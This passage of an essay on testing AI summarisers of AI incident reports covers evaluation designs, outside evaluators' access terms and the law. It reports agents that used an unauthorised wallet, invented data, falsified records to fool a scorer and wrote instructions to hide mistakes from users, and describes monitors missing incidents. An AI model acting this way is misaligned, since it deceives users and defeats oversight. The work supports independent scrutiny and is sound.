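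The transcript is also a good test of whether a summariser uncritically accepts an agent's account. Anthropic's monitor, which missed this incident, flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. An evaluator could likewise test a summariser on the transcript with and without the reasoning.

Removing the reasoning would not be a reliable fix, though. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model acknowledged in its reasoning the harm it had done. Anthropic believes its monitor would probably have missed the incident without that acknowledgement.

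### Writing invented reports

With an invented report, the evaluator can know the correct answers before the text is written. There is some precedent in healthcare. Cosma, Kumar and colleagues used both real and invented reports to test a tool that sorted the factors behind maternity incidents. In a later paper, *Intelligent Multi-Document Summarisation for Extracting Insights on Racial Inequalities* (2024), they used AI to summarise passages from 188 anonymised maternity investigations. But they scored the summaries on qualities such as variety of vocabulary and similarity to the source, which would not reveal a wrong fact.

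An evaluator could build a set of invented AI incident reports as follows.

1. Write the facts first. Mark which are critical and which the investigators could not establish, and list any false statements that the agent will make about itself.
2. Plan the set so that severity, length, cause and the agent's honesty vary independently. Include some harmless cases.
3. Generate the text from the facts, preferably with a model from a different developer than the summariser's. Add the kinds of material that Ezell and colleagues consider useful to investigators, such as activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools.
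4. Ask someone who has not seen the facts to list what the text says, and correct any differences. The generating model may have dropped a fact or added one.
5. Have experts check the realism of the reports. Mix them with real public ones and ask the experts to pick out the invented ones. If the two kinds are equally common and the experts are right only about half the time, they can't tell them apart.
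6. Keep part of the set unused until the developer has changed the summariser, so that a better score can't come from tuning the system to known reports.

The second step prevents a common problem in which the serious incidents are also the long ones, so a low score on them could be due to either severity or length. Three levels of severity, three lengths, three kinds of cause and two versions of the agent's account make 54 combinations, or 108 reports with two for each combination. Severity and dishonesty should also vary separately. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope) separately from deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence).

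Evaluators can base realistic misleading accounts on incidents that OpenAI has disclosed. Forlini reports that one agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another invented figures for a California county and presented them as data from the requested source. IT-Online describes a subtler case from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes a summary of its work so far when a long task continues in a new context window. In these summaries, many copies of the model included instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. Invented transcripts should include such instructions, because a summariser might obey them instead of reporting them.

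An evaluator who needs a million-word transcript can run a real agent in a simulated environment that tempts it to break a rule, and take the key facts from the simulator's log. Writing a transcript that long from a list of facts is hardly practical. In 2025 Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to produce thousands of simulated interactions for a study of OpenAI's models, and reviewed them by hand and with summaries written by Claude. Anthropic has also published a version of its simulation tool, called Petri, which outside evaluators can use.

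### Paired reports

A summary can be correct by luck. A summariser that describes every login as unauthorised will be right about most incidents, even if the report's information about permission has no effect on its summaries. The evaluator can detect this by writing two reports that differ in a single fact and checking whether the summaries differ accordingly.

To prepare the invented Tolland Freight report for this, the evaluator removes the instruction not to log in, because it would contradict a version in which the login was allowed. In its place, the first line of one version states that Tolland "had refused" to let the agent log in to its booking system and download records, while the first line of the other states that Tolland "had agreed". The evaluator also deletes the last line from both versions, since the investigators' severity rating would reveal the answer. Everything else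 stays the same, including the agent's remark that the login was "probably not allowed".

The summary of the "refused" version should state that the agent broke into the system. The summary of the "agreed" version should state that the agent had permission but apparently didn't know. Its severity rating should be lower, though perhaps not the lowest possible, because the agent still acted against what it believed to be the rules and misdescribed the data. Both summaries should include the 412 records, the 38 with personal details and the unread alert. If the second summary still describes a break-in, the summariser has probably relied on the agent's remark or on what usually happens.

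Other pairs can test other faults.

| What differs | Version A | Version B | What should change in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the alert | Nobody read it until 28 April | An engineer read it within the hour | The account of the response |
| The agent's final message | "Public price data" | "412 booking records, 38 with personal details" | Whether the agent misled the tester |
| The missing log | Four minutes are missing | The log is complete | How certain it is that no data left the test environment |
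| The agent's model | The developer's own | A competitor's | Only the model's name |
| The carrier | Tolland Freight | Another invented name | Only the carrier's name |

The pair with different models tests whether the summariser is more lenient towards its own developer's models. The pair with different carriers is a control, because any change in the summary beyond the carrier's name must be due to chance or to something irrelevant in the name.

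The evaluator should count a pair as passed only if both summaries are right. A summariser that describes every login as unauthorised gets half the authorisation reports right but passes no pairs.

A summariser's output also varies between runs. MIT ran each of its models three times on the same public incidents. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its classification 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. With a model as variable as Haiku 4.5, the results would differ for many pairs even if the two texts were identical. The evaluator should therefore run each version several times. If the severity rating falls in 70% of authorisation pairs but in only 10% of repeat runs on the same text, the changed fact probably accounts for most of the difference.

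Anthropic made a similar comparison in one of its experiments with edited transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic reran the model from the transcript, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), but adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%. The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on apparent permission than on whether the target was real. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for a summariser of incident reports.

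Paired reports also reduce the effect of errors by judge models. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a judge that is somewhat too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

### Planted reports

An evaluator with access only to the public version of a model can't test the developer's prompts, search steps or sub-agents. Planted reports solve much of this problem. The evaluator sends the developer invented reports, a small group of the developer's staff adds them to the real records, and the summariser processes them as usual. The developer then returns only the outputs for the planted reports, so the evaluator sees nothing about real incidents.

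An evaluator can plant reports to test whether the summariser finds an incident and describes it correctly. The share of planted reports it finds can help estimate how many real ones it misses. To test the search, the evaluator has to provide raw transcripts in the developer's own format, with realistic dates and identifiers, because a tidy written report in a folder of agent logs would be easy to spot.

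The developer also needs to take precautions, because staff who don't know about the test might warn a company that was never attacked, or include the invented cases in figures for a regulator. Someone must keep a list of the planted reports, stop any action based on them and remove them afterwards. If the summariser combines many incidents into one overview, returning the whole overview would reveal real cases. The developer could instead report which planted incidents appear in it and return only the sentences about them.

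A developer that knows which reports are planted could also run the system on them several times and return the best summaries. Agreeing in advance on a deadline and the number of runs makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

### How Resaro redesigned its test

Outside evaluators sometimes learn only after planning a test that they can't have the data. AI Verify Foundation describes how this happened to the testing company Resaro in its Singapore pilot with the drug company MSD. MSD's system, iRAP, drafts reports from each clinical trial's protocol (the study plan), tables and figures. Resaro had expected to receive these inputs and compare them with the drafts, but the system's architecture and MSD's data rules prevented this.

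MSD's staff spent about two weeks obtaining approvals, and Resaro received one finished report on a publicly available trial. Resaro spent about a week reconstructing the inputs from that report and another week running the tests and reviewing the results. It could still check whether the report's AI-written paragraphs contradicted its tables and protocol passages. Resaro also had iRAP's library of prompts, so it could check whether the text followed MSD's instructions.

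But one report can't show how iRAP performs on other kinds of trials, and restrictions on access prevented Resaro from testing the AI components separately. The team avoided invented data because it would not have accurately captured each trial's own design, terminology and data structure. This concern was reasonable, but with an invented trial, Resaro would have known all the inputs and could have checked for omissions. If MSD had permitted it, using a small invented set alongside the real report would have covered more of the possible errors.

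The foundation advises confirming access and data flows early. For incident reports, an evaluator might ask the developer for one sample record in the real format, with its contents replaced, before designing the evaluation.

### Would real reports give the same results?

Invented reports may be too easy to summarise, because the people who write them tend to include only what matters, while real transcripts are full of failed commands and abandoned plans. AI-written text can also reveal to a model that a test is fake. Anthropic recreated its hacking incidents in simulation and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when it believed that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic notes that the simulated human messages, which a model had written, may have revealed that the situation was fake.

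A summariser that recognises an invented incident might take more care than usual, or rate the incident as less severe because no real person was affected. The evaluator can ask the model, in a separate run, whether each report seems real, then compare scores for the reports it labels real and those it labels invented. If the scores differ, the evaluator should give more weight to scores from the reports labelled real.

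Public reports are real, but the summariser's model may have been trained on them and on articles explaining what happened. It could then supply facts from memory that it failed to find in the source. Paired reports can reveal this too. For example, 15 systems installed the Mythos 5 package. The evaluator could copy the transcript and change every trace of that number to show nine. If the summary still gives 15, the model has used its memory. Public accounts also contain errors that a model may have learned. Anthropic first wrote in September that PyPI had removed the package after about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour.

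Incidents that became public after the model's training are safer to test with, but only until the developer trains a new model. An evaluator should also get written assurance that the developer will not train on the invented reports.

A test through a public interface mainly evaluates the model. The developer's full system may do better because of its prompts and repeated checks, or worse because its search misses the relevant passage. If the developer shares its prompts, as MSD did, the evaluator can build a closer copy of the system. Tests with planted reports come closer still to evaluating the full system, although the reports are invented.

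### A bridging study

The developer could test how far results on invented reports apply to real ones. It would score summaries of a small set of real reports by the evaluator's rules and release only how those scores differ from the scores on invented reports. No developer appears to have published such a *bridging study* for incident summaries, so the design below is a proposal.

1. The developer numbers its real incident reports, and the evaluator picks 50 numbers at random.
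2. The developer's experts write the key facts for those 50 reports before seeing the summaries, using the evaluator's written rules.
3. The same experts score the summaries of the 50 real reports and of 50 invented ones.
4. The developer releases the difference between the two average scores, along with its margin of error.

Suppose the evaluator measures a coverage of 0.82 on the invented reports, and the developer reports that coverage was 0.10 lower on the real ones. The estimate for real reports is then 0.72. Asking the developer for the difference, rather than the score on real reports, removes errors that affect both sets equally. For example, if the developer's experts are lenient and score every summary 0.04 too high, the difference stays the same.

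Leniency doesn't cancel out if the experts show it only towards summaries of real reports, perhaps because those summaries affect the company's reputation. The evaluator can check part of this by asking for the experts' marks on the invented reports, which contain nothing confidential, and comparing them with its own. To check the marks on the real reports, someone independent would have to read at least a few of those reports.

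Fifty reports in each set give only a rough answer. If coverage varies between reports with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. With 200 reports in each set, it runs from about 0.07 to 0.13. The two sets should also have a similar mix of severity and length, since otherwise the difference might only reflect harder cases in one set.

The developer should report separate differences for coverage, faithfulness and severity, because a summariser could omit few facts from real reports but still understate how serious the incidents were. Testing 50 real reports would give little reassurance about rare but dangerous errors, because even if none of the summaries contained one, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

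## On what terms can outsiders read the reports themselves?

Some checks, such as checking the experts' marks in a bridging study, require an outsider to read real reports. A few outsiders have already read developers' incident records or other confidential files. How much the public can rely on their findings depends largely on the terms they agreed to beforehand, especially who chose the questions and documents and who could remove material from the published text.

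### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

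The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR therefore could not check any AI summaries that OpenAI's staff had relied on, though it could describe errors made by its own analysis agents.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems. Instead, OpenAI's staff supplied data at their request several times. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

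METR wrote a private report for OpenAI as well as the public one. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning verbatim more than 100 times. The public report was limited to thirty verbatim quotes, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The agreement guaranteed METR the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

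According to a redaction statement at the top of METR's public report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. One such note marks missing details about how OpenAI trained and used the research model. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but METR had at least seen the removed text.

Paraphrasing would be a bigger problem in a test of a summariser. Whether a summary has softened the account of an agent's conduct can depend on a few words in the source, so a reader who sees only a paraphrase can't judge it. But the test's main results are scores, which the evaluator can publish without quoting anything.

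METR's access to the transcripts ended when it left OpenAI's offices, and some auditors might face stricter conditions. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that auditors who need access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) should work in secure reading rooms like those the nuclear industry and intelligence services use. Visitors hand in their phones, and staff regularly inspect the soundproofed room for hidden devices. If a developer used such a room for incident reports, it would probably keep the evaluator's notes there too, so the evaluator would have to finish all scoring before leaving.

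### Wider access at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR more access. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reported in August that METR would have access to all the transcripts and could run the models and examine their output. The agreement Anthropic announced in September also allows employees to share confidential information with METR.

| | OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
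|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, with the option to extend |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from the week of the attack | From the four incidents and from outside their dates |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main attacking model | Sampling access |
| Staff | Nine researchers in some depth | Employees, with permission to share confidential information |

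The permission for staff would be especially useful for testing a summariser, because an evaluator needs to know which version wrote a summary, what its prompt was, and whether anyone edited the result. The reports may not record this.

Evaluators with wide access may still be unable to show the public much of their evidence. METR's separate study of Anthropic's progress took about 11 weeks and included interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR's report on the hacking incidents could have the same problem.

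### Reading unredacted documents under contract

An evaluator can also review confidential documents without working at the company. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers used four criteria:

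- *Scope*: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether the reasons it gave publicly are sound.
- *Balance*: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- *Materiality*: whether the missing information affects any of the reviewers' substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could tell that the rest of the text was complete. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted evidence about how its models differed, and the final version included more detail.

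METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same criteria to five redactions in a later report. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. It did not review whether Anthropic should have published other information it had shared only in private correspondence.

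These criteria would suit a summariser test. If an evaluator quoted the invented Tolland summary, the developer could reasonably redact the sentence about the booking-number flaw until Tolland had fixed it. The developer would find it much harder to justify redacting the share of summaries that understated severity, because that figure is one of the main results and doesn't identify a customer or reveal a security flaw.

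When evaluators work from their own offices, they also have to protect the documents and their notes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. Staff practise answering awkward questions, since even confirming that METR has no access to something can reveal information. METR also logs slips and near misses.

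METR has also tried letting companies control which non-public facts it discloses, but not the final text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, though all four received a draft a week before publication.

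Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved information for the report. In a comparison of summarisers, a developer could withdraw after a bad result, and the published scores would make the industry look better than it is. METR also disclosed redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

### A public body that holds the reports

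The Bureau of Transportation Statistics holds the maritime near-miss reports under a law that could be a model for AI incidents. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) allows a US statistical agency to promise companies that it will use their information only for statistical purposes. The agency can't pass identifiable reports to regulators or release them under freedom of information law. Anyone who wilfully discloses them faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

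The agency can appoint outside researchers as its agents, who then accept the same duties and penalties as its staff. The researchers work under the agency's security rules, which also cover their notes. The agency checks the results for anything that could identify a company and decides what to publish, so a company cannot redact findings it dislikes.

Such an agency could publish the average coverage of AI summaries across several developers, because that is a statistic about a group. But the restriction to statistical purposes would prevent it from warning a regulator that one developer's summariser had hidden a particular dangerous incident. The agency would also have only the records that companies sent it. A 200-word report is easy to hand over, but the agency could not check where it came from unless the developer sent the transcripts too. No statistical agency appears to hold AI developers'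 incident reports on these terms.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with some of the resources its staff have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit them and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

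In October, Reuters reported that the terms under negotiation had been less generous. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

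A developer's right to redact an evaluation can give it nearly as much control as a right to approve publication. Reuters saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Everything in a summariser test derives from confidential reports, so a developer could argue that even the error rate is confidential unless the contract states otherwise.

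OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research and three other evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

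Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In a summariser test, if an engineer mentioned that staff routinely corrected summaries before filing them, the evaluator would need to see the earlier drafts or obtain OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that.

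Transluce can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar term in a contract for testing a summariser could prevent the evaluator from publishing anything if the summariser ran on an unreleased model.

Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and will not check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its assignment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run.

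Staff may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an evaluator would be wise to get written permission for employees to answer questions.

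### Why developers are cautious

Besides wanting to avoid embarrassment, developers fear that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, since the few organisations able to do this work often serve several competing companies. According to Reuters, measures under discussion include having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With so few qualified evaluators, such a ban could make it hard for some developers to find one.

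Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in its own systems, including one in March in which attackers stole a key for using public models. It believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. A collection of incident reports would be a more valuable target, since it could describe unfixed security holes.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's study of the company's progress. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others accelerate too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

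This argument is stronger for training methods than for a summariser's scores. A competitor learns little about building a better model from knowing that a summariser omits one critical fact in five. But a detailed list of the wording or behaviour that the summariser overlooks could help people or AI agents avoid detection. An evaluator could publish the omission rates and give the list only to the developer.

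### Does this count as independent?

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates. It does accept model access and free computing credits, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. It has also disclosed less visible pressures. Its wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions in its Hugging Face report. It also changed that report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In the four-company pilot, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by the conclusions of both reports.

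Critics object more to the scope. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the attack originated before the agreed dates. He said METR should have asked to include the earlier period and, if OpenAI refused, withdrawn or at least reported the gap. Another commenter replied that the report did say root causes were out of scope. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy organisation Encode AI, told Mission Local (2026) that the researchers had done a good job but had barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

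METR seems to have chosen its methods and reached its conclusions largely on its own. Its check for missing transcripts led OpenAI to supply more. But OpenAI decided the period and agreed to each question, so "independent" fairly describes how METR answered the questions, not how the parties chose them.

Even careful evaluators face risks. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an imbalance of power, with no uniform rules in place.

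### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
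- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

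These duties give outsiders little to read. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state will publish only an annual, anonymised overview. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires the overview to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, state official Jonathan Snow said that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The law's definitions help explain this. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The provision on deception comes closest to applying, because agents falsified some of their records. But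 METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the provision requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident can therefore be serious enough for a long outside investigation without being reportable.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

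The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also provides for outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but they assess the risks of models rather than the accuracy of incident reports.

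OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. An evaluator in California or the EU therefore needs the developer's consent to read the reports.

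### Proposals for compulsory investigation

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would bring in most of the cases disclosed in 2026. Finally, it recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, an evaluator could receive a summary whose source no longer exists.

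GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. This could improve the source reports as well as the summaries, because staff would have less reason to leave out damaging details. The remaining recommendations are to make agents easier to trace to their operators, to require repair plans, and to check that developers carry out those plans and share the lessons. None of the seven recommendations concerns the accuracy of the AI systems that analyse incidents.

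*Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework from the non-profit organisation AVERI, proposes regular audits of developers' safety and security practices. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. By that standard, a single test on reports chosen by the developer would provide little assurance. The evaluator would need to choose the reports itself and repeat the test as the summariser changed.

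Legal powers would stop a developer from quietly withdrawing or from limiting the questions to convenient ones, but they would not guarantee useful cooperation. METR depended on OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had assembled the data, and staff who fear a penalty may explain as little as they can.

### Model clauses for testing a summariser

No developer appears to have published a contract for an outside test of its incident summariser. The clauses below are a proposal that combines the arrangements above, and no developer has accepted them.

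1. **System.** The developer identifies the summariser's model version, prompts and search steps, and reports any changes during the test.
2. **Sample.** The evaluator draws reports at random from a complete numbered list. The developer gives a written reason for each one it withholds, and the evaluator publishes how many it withheld.
3. **Access.** Named readers see each sampled report, its transcripts and its existing summaries. They can run the summariser on the same material without safety filters that would block it.
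4. **Questions.** The evaluator may ask to extend the dates or the questions, and may publish any refusal.
5. **Staff.** Employees have written permission to answer questions about the summariser, and the developer may not punish them for doing so.
6. **Notes.** Notes that quote reports stay on a system that both sides have approved. Scores without quotations leave with the evaluator. The developer keeps the reports and notes for a year, and the evaluator can return to recheck disputed scores.
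7. **Results.** The developer may not redact the sample size, faithfulness, coverage, critical coverage, severity errors or margins of error. Both sides agree in advance how to round or group these figures to protect individual cases.
8. **Redactions.** The developer has 14 days to request other redactions and must give a reason for each. An unfavourable finding is not a valid reason. The evaluator marks every redaction and states whether it affects the conclusions.
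9. **Disputes.** A third person, chosen before the test and cleared to read both versions, settles disagreements about redactions.
10. **Urgent dangers.** If the evaluator finds a victim or an unfixed security hole that the developer has overlooked, the developer must warn those affected by an agreed deadline.
11. **Interests.** The evaluator publishes any payment, free credits or work for competitors, and its staff may not use the developer's secrets elsewhere.
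12. **Withdrawal.** Either side may end the test, but the evaluator may publish that it began, who ended it and how many reports it had scored.

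## How can a test be run on reports that no outsider reads?

Some developers may refuse to let outsiders read their incident reports on any terms. An evaluator can still test the summariser by running the scoring where the developer keeps the reports, so that only the scores leave.

### Mock data and remote scoring

The simplest version needs no special hardware. The developer gives the evaluator *mock data* (invented records in the same format as the real ones), which the evaluator uses to write and debug scoring code. The developer then reads the code, runs it on the real reports and their summaries, and returns the kinds of scores both sides agreed on beforehand.

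*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a test of this kind, run in 2023 at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Outside researchers wanted to know whether its recommendation algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion put its viewing data on a secure server, gave the researchers mock data, reviewed their question and code, and let the code run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They never saw the real data, so the project did not need an extensive legal review.

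Dailymotion's data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it, and code can compare such fields directly. Summaries are harder to score. Code could check that a summary gives the same severity rating as the report and that every number in the summary appears in the report, but the flawed summary of the invented Tolland Freight report would pass both checks. Its severity rating is right, and the number in "38 booking records" does appear in the report, though not as the number of records downloaded. To catch the error, the code needs a list of key facts or a judge model, and the developer has to run that check too.

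The evaluator also has to trust the developer, who could alter the code, leave out the worst reports, use a better summariser than the one its staff rely on, or repeat the run until the scores improved. Code that works on tidy mock data may also skip real records with an unexpected layout without anyone noticing, so it should at least count the records it skips. Beers and Toner suggest that future systems could stop owners from deleting logs or swapping the model under test. In the deployments they describe, the owner could also veto any question.

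### Why evaluators have secrets too

A developer that approves the scoring code gets to read it, and this can spoil the test. Suppose the code gives a mark to any summary that mentions a gap in the logs when the report has one. The developer could add "some logs may be missing" to every summary and get the mark without making the summaries any better.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, compare this with Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and the emission controls underperformed outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this would have been harder if Volkswagen had known the test conditions less precisely. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need software to detect one.

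A *mutual privacy problem* arises when each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. In a summariser test, the evaluator needs results that depend on the developer's reports, and the developer wants assurance that the evaluator's code won't leak them. The developer could get this assurance by reading the code, but that would reveal the evaluator's secret scoring rules.

One solution is a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets and passes on only what each side needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues think this could be politically difficult, because the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave lets a computer do much of the intermediary's job.

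### How a secure enclave works

A *secure enclave* is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organisations can use one to run a test without seeing each other's files.

1. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. Anyone who copies the memory or the disk, including the cloud company, gets unreadable data.
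2. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the layer before it computes a *hash* of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. Engineers call this step *measurement*.
3. The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement of exactly which software is running is an *attestation*. Each party supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
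4. A hash alone doesn't show what the software does. The software's authors therefore publish the source code and make the build *reproducible*, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file with an identical hash. If the enclave is running something else, a single honest person who rebuilds the software can expose it.
5. Both parties upload their files and code through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The code runs only after both have approved it. If one side wants to hide part of its code, software can confirm that the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
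6. The enclave sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key.

Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which writes the lowest layers of software and doesn't publish their source. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that hosted the machine itself would have time and opportunity for such an attack, so the evaluator should prefer to have a cloud company with no stake in the result host it.

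Faults in the software around the chip can also undo the protection. WhatsApp's Private Inference uses enclaves to summarise users' private messages without letting Meta, which owns WhatsApp, read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that the security company Trail of Bits found before the launch. These flaws compromised users' privacy, and Meta has since fixed them. Trail of Bits warns that every unmeasured input and every missing check can become a vulnerability. For example, if an enclave reads an unmeasured settings file, someone could change the enclave's behaviour by editing the file, without changing the attestation.

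### From GPT-2 to Gemini

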